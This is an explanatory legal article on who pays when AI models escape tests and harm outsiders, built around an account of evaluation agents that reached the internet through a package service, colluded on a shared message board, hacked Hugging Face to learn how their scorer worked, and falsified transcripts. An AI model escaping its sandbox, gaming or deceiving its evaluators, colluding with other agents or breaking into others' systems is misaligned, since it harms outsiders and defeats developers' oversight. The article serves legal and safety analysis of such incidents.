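# Liability when an AI model escapes testing or internal use and harms outsiders

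## What tort law asks and when a model counts as escaped

Liability for escaped AI models concerns who must pay when a company's AI model gets out of the setting meant to contain it and harms someone with no connection to the company. The subject was mostly hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a system it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Its competitor Anthropic later said that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, as Tucker reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). In the United States, tort law would govern most claims for compensation over such events.

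Suppose a laboratory tests how well its new model finds security holes by running it on a practice network that the engineers believe is sealed. Overnight, the model gets onto the internet, obtains a password and enters a server belonging to an accounting firm in another state. The firm takes the server offline for two days, hires investigators and writes to its clients, at a total cost of $60,000.

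The accounting firm is an outsider, or "third party" in legal terms, meaning a person or organisation harmed by a model that it neither used nor agreed to be exposed to. The laboratory is the developer, the company that trained the model. The two have no contract, so the firm cannot sue for breach of one, and the laboratory cannot rely on terms of service in which the firm gave up its right to sue. The firm's remaining option is to sue for a tort, which is a civil wrong other than breach of contract for which a court can order compensation.

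### What the firm would have to prove

In any tort claim for damages, the firm must show that it suffered a kind of loss the law compensates and that something the defendant is responsible for caused it. The firm also needs a legal ground for shifting the cost to the defendant, and different grounds require quite different proof.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The firm would have to show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care, that the laboratory took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused the loss. Foreseeability matters throughout, since nobody has to guard against a danger that a sensible person in the same position could not have predicted. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law-review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only tort liability that clearly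 applies to AI developers under existing law. Most of the evidence would be in the laboratory's own logs and messages, but the firm might not need all of it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a court can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how careful it was. The firm would not have to prove that the laboratory was careless, but it would first have to persuade the court that testing such a model belongs with the few activities that courts treat this way, such as blasting or keeping wild animals. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the situation was like that of a tiger whose owner put no lock on the cage. His example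 describes negligence, because the owner's fault is the missing lock. Under the traditional rule for wild animals, the owner is liable even if the tiger broke a sound lock. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's tort because of their relationship, above all that of employer and employee. If an engineer carelessly left a connection open, the laboratory is liable for the engineer's negligence, and the injured firm need not show that anyone in management did wrong. Holding the laboratory vicariously liable for the break-in itself is harder, because the firm would have to persuade a court to treat the model as if it were an employee. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston, quoted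 in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, writes that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law for now treats the same act by an AI agent very differently. Even the human case is less certain than he suggests, since an employer can dispute whether the hacking fell within the scope of the job.

Product liability makes those who supply a defective product liable for the harm it does to bystanders as well as buyers. The firm would have to show that the model is a product, that it was defective and that the laboratory supplied it to someone. A laboratory that is still testing a model has not supplied it to anyone. Ramakrishnan counts among the doctrine's main limits that it does not cover harm a model causes without commercial sale or distribution. It is also unsettled whether software is a product.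 In lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's lawyers argue that the chatbot is a changing online service and not a "product", according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

The firm might also turn to computer intrusion statutes, chiefly the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* cites several law firms as noting that no court has decided how to find intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion.

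### What a court can order

Compensatory damages aim to put the firm back where it would have been without the break-in. But its $60,000 bill may count as pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing such loss only in narrow circumstances. So even if the firm proved the laboratory careless, it might recover nothing unless it could show that the bill resulted from damage to its server or data.

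Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. Ordinary carelessness does not justify them. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A laboratory that knew its models had escaped before and kept the same arrangements would face a greater risk of punitive damages than one dealing with its first escape.

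An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It is meant to prevent future harm and does not compensate anyone for past harm. Much of the litigation that followed the July break-in seeks injunctions. In September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). In November four nonprofits sued five developers, seeking an order to bar further development of the most advanced models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

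A state can seek both a court order to end the harm and civil penalties. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, asks for an order making OpenAI remove an alleged public nuisance, together with penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 against each defendant for every violation proven at trial. Civil penalties go to public funds, so they would punish OpenAI without reimbursing Hugging Face, whose servers its models entered. Hugging Face has not sued, and its head, Clément Delangue, has said that he has no plans to. The lawsuits have so far barely addressed who pays for the cleanup, which is the plainest question in the accounting firm's case.

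### Why the firm cannot sue the model

Only a legal person can be a defendant, which means someone or something that the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property and appear in court. Human beings are legal persons, and statutes give companies the same status. American law has not given it to AI models, and a judgment against a model would be worthless anyway because a model owns nothing to pay with. Similarly, AI cannot by itself qualify as an author or inventor under US intellectual property law, as Ritti noted in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (2026).

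A model's lack of a mind is at most part of the obstacle. Corporations have no minds either, yet courts impute intent to them, as the law firm Jones Walker observes in discussing work by the scholars Gervais and Nay. Lawmakers confer legal personality when they find it useful, and they could in principle confer it on AI models. Doing so would help the accounting firm only if someone also gave the model money or insurance.

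An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee commits a tort. A model is not a legal person, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a tort, and the laboratory cannot be vicariously liable for one. Ramakrishnan therefore puts "torts" in quotation marks when he writes about models, and asks what their conduct would amount to if they were legal persons.

Someone may still be liable for the loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held in 2024 that a business cannot disclaim what its AI agent tells a customer by treating the agent as a separate legal entity, according to a guide for businesses by Insure Your Agent. The decision shows a tribunal refusing to let a company avoid responsibility by blaming its software. It is weak authority for an outsider whose server a model has entered, however, because the claimant was a customer relying on a chatbot that was doing its ordinary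 job. The possible defendants are companies and people, starting with the developer and perhaps including a contractor that ran the test or the host of the computers. Any of them may try the autonomy defence, the argument that the defendant is not liable because the AI acted on its own. A new California statute bars this defence.

### Whose use it was, and what counts as an escape

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as writing software, whether or not the public ever has access to it. Both are forms of first-party use, which means any running of a model by its own developer, including training. Lecher reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) that OpenAI was evaluating internal research models when its agents reached Hugging Face. That break-in therefore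 arose from first-party use. A test that a contractor runs on the developer's behalf is a borderline case, because the developer ordered the test but didn't run the model itself.

Customer misuse is harm done by someone outside the developer who uses the model for a wrongful purpose. The Tumbler Ridge suits allege this kind of misuse. An OpenAI user chose to kill, and the parties dispute what the company owed to people whom that user might hurt. When a developer runs its own model, no outside user shares the blame.

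Some cases fit neither description. Axios reports the case of an Australian man who wanted a place in a full fitness class and left the task to his AI agent. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking system and took another person's place for him. The developer was not running the model, and the customer's purpose was innocent.

A model escapes when it reaches systems outside the environment in which its developer or tester meant to keep it. It can do this without copying itself, by sending commands to someone else's computers while still running on the developer's. The definition depends on where the developer or tester meant the model to stay, so a model that gets out through a connection left open by accident has also escaped.

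A model can escape without its developer owing anyone damages. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent left its sandbox, or sealed-off environment, during a training run and used an outside chatbot. The run allegedly continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems had detected the behaviour, according to IBTimes UK. If these allegations are true, the agent escaped, and the incident may be evidence of poor supervision, but an outsider could claim damages only if it had suffered a loss.

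### How a model comes to exceed its bounds

A model may use wrongful means to reach a goal that someone assigned. The Hugging Face break-in seems to be an example. The agents had to complete an exercise in exploiting software flaws, and Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents went looking for the reference solutions instead of solving it. The theft appears to have served the exercise, though this classification is debatable because nobody told the agents to steal the answers. Tucker likewise describes a system that sought information it needed for a task. A developer will find it hard to call such conduct wholly unconnected with its instructions.

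A model may also pursue a goal that nobody assigned. Suppose that the laboratory's model, told to tidy a database, began writing to the police about an unsolved murder. The nonprofits' complaint alleges a similar incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police without human control. Whether that incident is an example depends on what the operators had asked the model to do. When nobody assigned the goal, the developer has its best chance of arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm. Comparing the model to an employee would also give weaker support for holding the developer liable, because employers are often not liable for workers who act for their own purposes.

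A human mistake may also give a model access it should never have had. Meta said one of its models hacked another company during a security test after Irregular, the firm running the test, had misconfigured it and given the model internet access, Independent Tribune reports. This is the most familiar kind of case for a negligence claim, because the claimant can identify what a particular person did badly.

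More than one explanation can apply to the same incident. According to Meta, a misconfiguration gave its model access to the internet, but internet access alone does not cause a break-in to anyone's systems. A defendant will tend to stress whichever part of the incident was harder to foresee, and a claimant will tend to stress the part that a careful engineer would have prevented.

### The two questions

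Whether developers should remain liable when their own models escape is a separate question from what current law would do for the accounting firm. A settled rule can still be a bad one, and some proposals would make developers pay in cases where today's law probably would not. In The Straits Times, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah describes the main division as between people who want strict liability whenever a company's agent breaks out and does damage, and people who would ask whether the company was negligent or the accident unavoidable. The argument for liability is that developers who expect to pay have a reason to find dangers early. Ramakrishnan objects that the stricter versions may suppress the benefits that models bring to people other than their developers. He also worries that any liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they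 are well placed to find.

The first question has no direct precedent. No court is known to have ruled on such an escape by mid-November 2026, and reports from the rest of that month mention no ruling. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* (2026), published within a week of the state's suit, reports only that it was filed. Florida's motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (2026). Even the suits over harm by users are at an early stage. In late November, OpenAI was asking a Florida federal court to dismiss claims over a 2025 university shooting, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

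The closest appellate decision came on 5 August 2026, when a federal appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed on its claim that the AI company Perplexity's agents had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Those agents were acting for users who wanted them there, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases where nobody sent the model. Calo told The Straits Times that OpenAI could use the lack of precedent if an outsider sued it, but that later defendants could not, since proving that someone could have anticipated an escape "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

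## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the July break-in depends largely on what its staff had already seen its models do. OpenAI published much of that evidence on 26 August 2026 in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same day, reports on six days that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

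A claimant can generally use a company's published statements against it in court, but the hearsay rules make it hard for the company to use them in its own favour. METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's but narrower. METR took no payment, though it used OpenAI's models for free in its analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its report, so the evidence about May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

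### What OpenAI was testing

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task specifies a flaw and a target program. To pass, an agent (a running copy of a model that has tools and works through many steps alone) must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions made clear that getting the flag any other way would not count.

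OpenAI ran the evaluation on several models, and two of them took part in the break-in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

OpenAI normally uses filters to stop its models from carrying out dangerous hacking requests. It switched them off for ExploitGym to find out the most its models could do, and it uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The agents also ran without two safeguards available in OpenAI's commercial coding agent: standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that can review riskier actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the commercial set-up could cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%.

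Many of the tasks could not be solved honestly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents work on a task for far longer than its commercial products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to try forbidden methods.

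Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. But agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages through an internal service that could connect to the internet. Many agents shared this service, and it did not keep their activity separate, so it gave them a possible route to each other as well as to the internet.

### What the agents did and what they were after

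On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations after a short stoppage, launching tens of thousands of agents. Early on 8 July some of them reached the public internet through the package service. That evening an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other users of the service could see it, and other agents began to answer. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

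In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues explain the break-in somewhat differently. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a scorer, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

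The evidence on motive is not very firm. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators did not have time to inspect its classifications in detail. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face also revised its account of the motive, replacing stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

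Both motives served the test that OpenAI had set. But many agents also worked for each other, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which nobody had asked them to do. This makes a claimant's case harder, because OpenAI could argue that this was a new goal it had no reason to expect. The claimant could reply that OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and that OpenAI itself believes this training generalised to unauthorised cooperation.

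The transcripts also bear on intent, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. In a sample of them, agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This evidence does not settle whether a court would attribute a model's reasoning to the company running it.

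Lawyers would have to treat the records with some care, because agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contain some falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the attacking agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The earliest actions took place on other companies' systems, which the agents used to reach Hugging Face. The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July and were running their own commands there by that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access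 across several groups of servers. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents first extracted confidential data.

### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI's report describes at least two months of related behaviour before the break-in.

On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files from the internet but had no internet access. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, an agent with permission to use the internet searched for the same file on Hugging Face, using a Hugging Face user's access key that was already exposed online.

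By 26 May, agents had escaped through the package service and reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access, so some OpenAI staff had seen signs of an escape about six weeks before the break-in. Also on 26 May, OpenAI agents in a separate project found six exposed access keys of Hugging Face users and used them without permission to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this project was connected to the July attack.

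On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the evaluation. They found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued until the agents' traffic knocked the service offline late on 4 July.

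On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service, and they shut it down. Over the next day OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the flaws it had identified and brought a rebuilt version online. It told the software's maker about the vulnerability on 6 July. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

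OpenAI could draw on its own report for a defence. The agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw, different from the one they had used to take control in June. OpenAI also maintains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board when they dealt with the outage. But it concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, though whether that amounts to carelessness is a separate legal question.

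OpenAI has admitted everything in this sequence, so a claimant could establish the dates without relying on a complaint's allegations. California alleges a later escape, on 20 September, which may help to show how OpenAI behaved after the break-in but cannot show what the company knew beforehand.

Researchers also knew well before July that models cheat on tests. OpenAI describes this cheating, known as reward hacking, as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier language models, and cites its own work on it from a decade ago. In a May 2026 risk report that Wijk and colleagues cite, METR wrote that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. This general knowledge makes cheating foreseeable, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected agents to attack another company. The events of 26 May and 26 June matter more on that question.

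OpenAI's later review also found that, during training, the models involved had increasingly probed systems outside their assigned tasks. Some of this probing earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. OpenAI identified the trend only after the incident, so it is poor evidence of what staff knew in July. A claimant could still use it to argue that the company should have checked earlier.

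### The harm to Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's report, agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected login details for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system, and dozens of keys to outside services. They also changed one private code repository and proposed a further change, which never reached the live product.

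Some of the data belonged to other people. Agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They also copied private data into public parts of the Hugging Face site, in at least one case after encrypting it. The owners of such data could have separate claims as outsiders, particularly if the exposure caused them a loss.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

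Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their own access keys. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on the company's own computers.

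Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report gives the cost of this work. METR's investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days of analysis. That gives some idea of how much material the incident produced, but Hugging Face did not bear that cost. Hugging Face's losses probably include staff time and specialists' fees, which a court might treat as pure economic loss.

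### Who detected it and when

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses AI to sort through security alerts. It reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI got its first useful clue on 19 July, when an alert led staff to agents that had been breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. Staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the logins while responding to the attack, and its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned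 from this exchange that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, a day after it made the connection and eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI deserves credit for the quick announcement, but not for how long it took to detect the attack. Had Hugging Face relied on OpenAI to notice it, the agents could have stayed in Hugging Face's systems for about another week. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym while it investigated and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

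OpenAI's first statement called the research model "pre-release", which suggested that it might soon become a product. On 28 July the company clarified that it had never intended to release the model, and disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, came closest to giving a public reason on the day OpenAI took responsibility, when he said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

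The companies also had practical reasons to stay on good terms. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and after the break-in it gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme that offers OpenAI's models for cyber defence. Delangue publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Neither he nor OpenAI has presented these arrangements as compensation, and any influence they had on his decision can only be inferred.

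The absence of malice would weaken a claim for punitive damages but not a negligence claim. Delangue said he had no plans to sue, but his statement is not a legal release, so Hugging Face could still sue until the time limit for a claim runs out. His statement also does not bind the user whose private file the agents downloaded or the owners of the other accounts the agents used.

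## A negligence claim over the Hugging Face break-in

If Hugging Face changed its mind and sued, negligence would be its most likely claim. It would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Experts who spoke to The Straits Times saw more potential in a civil case than in a criminal one, where the burden of proof is higher. Ryan Calo doubted that a prosecution would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show that the accused company was at least reckless.

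Weil says in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that a lawsuit would not face the usual practical obstacles. OpenAI has identified itself, has publicly described its decision to weaken the models' safeguards, and can afford to pay. He thinks the main difficulty is proving fault. Evidence that has emerged since he wrote makes fault easier to prove, and the rules on financial loss may now be the greater obstacle.

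California law is the natural starting point because OpenAI is headquartered there. A court might instead apply the law of New York, where Hugging Face is headquartered, but the elements of negligence are much the same in both states.

### Duty

California law requires people to take ordinary care not to injure others, and courts make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. Hugging Face's best argument is that OpenAI created the danger by running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test with their filters off. Courts hesitate to hold one party liable for another's crime, but no outside criminal took part in this break-in. Even when a criminal is involved, the keeper of something dangerous may owe a duty to strangers. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against a thief who might kill with it. Hugging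 Face could argue that if a laboratory must guard a dangerous thing against theft, it must also guard against the thing getting out by itself.

OpenAI could reply that the default duty protects people from bodily injury and property damage, and that the break-in caused neither. This is its best argument on duty, and whether it succeeds depends on how a court classifies Hugging Face's losses. California courts also consider the consequences for the community when deciding whether a duty exists, so OpenAI could argue that liability would discourage tests the public needs. But denying any duty would protect careless testers as well as careful ones. A court can instead protect careful testers by finding that they did not breach the duty.

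*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that ordinary tort law can handle most harm by AI agents with modest adjustments. It identifies software developers' two main duties as making reliable software and giving users adequate instructions. Neither duty helps Hugging Face much, because it was not using the agents that attacked it. Its claim would rely instead on the general duty to take care when one's conduct puts others at risk of physical harm.

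Herbosch also argues for protecting outsiders on economic grounds. Leaving a loss with the victim can encourage the victim to be careful, but not if the victim doesn't know that the AI system is there. Hugging Face was somewhat better placed to protect itself, since any company with a website should expect attacks, and it did detect this one. But it had no influence over how OpenAI ran its tests.

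### Breach and the cost of precautions

Lawyers often explain breach with a cost-benefit test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Under this test, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Herbosch applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that errors that could do more damage call for more care, but that further improvement eventually costs more than it is worth. California jurors do not normally hear the formula. Under their standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

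Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a test network with no route to the internet, and an escape would do $50 million of harm. If the chance of an escape is 1%, the expected harm is $0.5 million, and the test does not require the developer to buy the network. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is $5 million, and the developer has to buy it. The threshold is 4%, where the expected harm equals the $2 million price. A developer that knows of earlier breakouts has reason to expect a higher chance of escape, so it may have to buy the network when a developer without that history would not.

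The example assumes that the new network would remove the risk entirely. If it only cut the risk from 10% to 7%, it would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm, less than its $2 million cost. OpenAI could use this point because it had repaired the flaws it knew about before restarting the evaluation, and the agents then got out through one that nobody had known about. The burden of a precaution also includes any benefit lost by taking it. OpenAI would have learned less about what its models could do if it had left the filters on.

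Weil thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI was unreasonable to relax the safeguards, but he is not sure it was, given what the company knew and what it stood to learn. He points out that OpenAI had a written specification forbidding what the models did, training meant to make them obey it, and an isolated test environment. His doubt is fair with respect to the filters, but he wrote in the week OpenAI first took responsibility, a month before it published its account of the warning signs in May and June.

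That account gives Hugging Face a better argument. It could accept that OpenAI had good reason to switch off the filters, but argue that OpenAI therefore needed much stronger containment. Two days after learning that someone had taken over the package service, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations with a rebuilt version of the same indirect route to the internet.

Hugging Face would have to say what OpenAI should have done. OpenAI could have kept copies of the necessary software inside the sealed network, so that the service did not need the internet. It could also have watched for outgoing traffic and stopped the evaluation when any appeared, or had a second model review risky actions, as its commercial coding agent can. OpenAI might object that such a review would have distorted the test. That objection is weaker if the reviewer blocked only attacks on computers outside the test, since OpenAI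 never wanted to measure those attacks.

Under California's rules of evidence, a claimant cannot prove negligence by showing that the defendant took new precautions after the accident. A judge might therefore not let Hugging Face use the monitoring that OpenAI has since introduced as proof of negligence. Hugging Face would probably need an expert to testify that similar monitoring was available and affordable in early July.

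### What sets the standard of care

Matthew Tokson told The Straits Times that judges and juries can apply a standard of care from product design, but he called that standard "a bit unwritten" because no AI agent had previously broken out and hacked other people. A court would have to work out the standard from several kinds of evidence, including what other developers do. Industry practice is relevant but not decisive, since a whole industry can be careless.

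Herbosch expects courts to hold AI developers to a high standard as professionals, though he notes that courts have hesitated to treat programmers as professionals. He would ask how well a system performs its intended task, whether a human can supervise it where mistakes would be serious, and whether the developer keeps accurate logs. His main examples are medical tools and self-driving cars, which typically fail by giving a wrong answer or making a bad manoeuvre. OpenAI's agents did harm because they were good at hacking, the skill being tested, so measuring their accuracy would not have shown whether they would stay within bounds. The questions about supervision and logging fit the incident better, because OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue after an alert and the package service mixed together the activity of many agents.

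Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise. California courts generally let a jury consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though breaking them is not automatically negligent. OpenAI's framework might help OpenAI. The April 2025 version required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models at the next level, "Critical". If neither model had reached "Critical", OpenAI could say that it followed its published plan. Hugging Face could answer that a company cannot lower its legal duty by publishing a lenient plan.

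California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Ramakrishnan notes that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

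The definition applies only to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in caused no harm on that scale. Hugging Face also could not sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek its penalties. California courts sometimes presume negligence when a defendant broke a statute, but only if the harm is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent.

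Hugging Face could still offer SB 53 as evidence of what a careful developer would have had in mind. Six months before the break-in, California already required developers to plan for dangers from internal use. The statute's findings also link public safety to developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. OpenAI would reply that SB 53 is mainly about planning for and disclosing catastrophes and contains no rules for building a sandbox. That is a good reply if the dispute is about a particular precaution, but a weaker one if OpenAI claims that nobody was thinking about autonomous cyberattacks.

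### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

At the end of July, Calo took the view that OpenAI could plead surprise but later defendants could not. The Straits Times described the escape at the time as a scenario that OpenAI's developers had not anticipated. In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents from May and June that make that description hard to defend. By 7 July, OpenAI had much the same reason to expect an escape as Calo's later defendants would, though an attack on another company was harder to predict.

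OpenAI's incident-response leaders failed to grasp what the message board meant. That may explain the decision to restart, but it is not a complete defence. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, and negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have realised.

Much would depend on how the court described the danger. Herbosch explains that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm, and he uses this rule to answer scholars who think AI is too unpredictable for negligence law. Hugging Face would describe the category as agents skilled at hacking breaking into computers outside their test. OpenAI would prefer a much narrower description, in which hundreds of agents cooperate to attack a company in order to understand a scoring system. Herbosch's rule favours the broader description. The reason for the attack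 was strange, but unauthorised access is the obvious danger when agents skilled at hacking escape a test.

### Causation

Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness, not just its evaluation, was a substantial factor in the break-in. Herbosch compares causation problems in AI cases to medical malpractice, where it can be hard to tell whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Hugging Face's task is easier in one respect, because both companies have detailed records and OpenAI admits that its agents carried out the break-in. But it is uncertain what would have happened if OpenAI had taken more care.

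OpenAI's best argument is that the escape relied on a previously unknown flaw, so even a careful developer who repaired the known flaws and restarted the evaluation would have suffered the same escape. This works well against a claim that OpenAI repaired the service badly, but not against a claim that the service should have had no internet connection, or that OpenAI should have noticed the escape and stopped the run. The agents first stole data from Hugging Face about three days after they reached the internet, and stopping the evaluation in that time would have prevented the theft.

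OpenAI might also argue that the agents' own choices broke the causal chain between its conduct and the harm. California's new statute limits that defence, and older law is also unfavourable to it. According to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan cites, even a human's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it risked such a crime. The same reasoning should apply when a model does the hacking. Weaknesses in Hugging Face's security would be more likely to reduce the damages it could recover than to defeat its claim.

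### Damage

The most serious problem for Hugging Face's claim is that its loss may be purely economic. Its costs probably came mainly from investigation and cleanup. Nobody was hurt, and as far as is known no hardware broke. If a court treats the loss as purely economic, OpenAI probably had no duty to avoid causing it, however careless OpenAI was.

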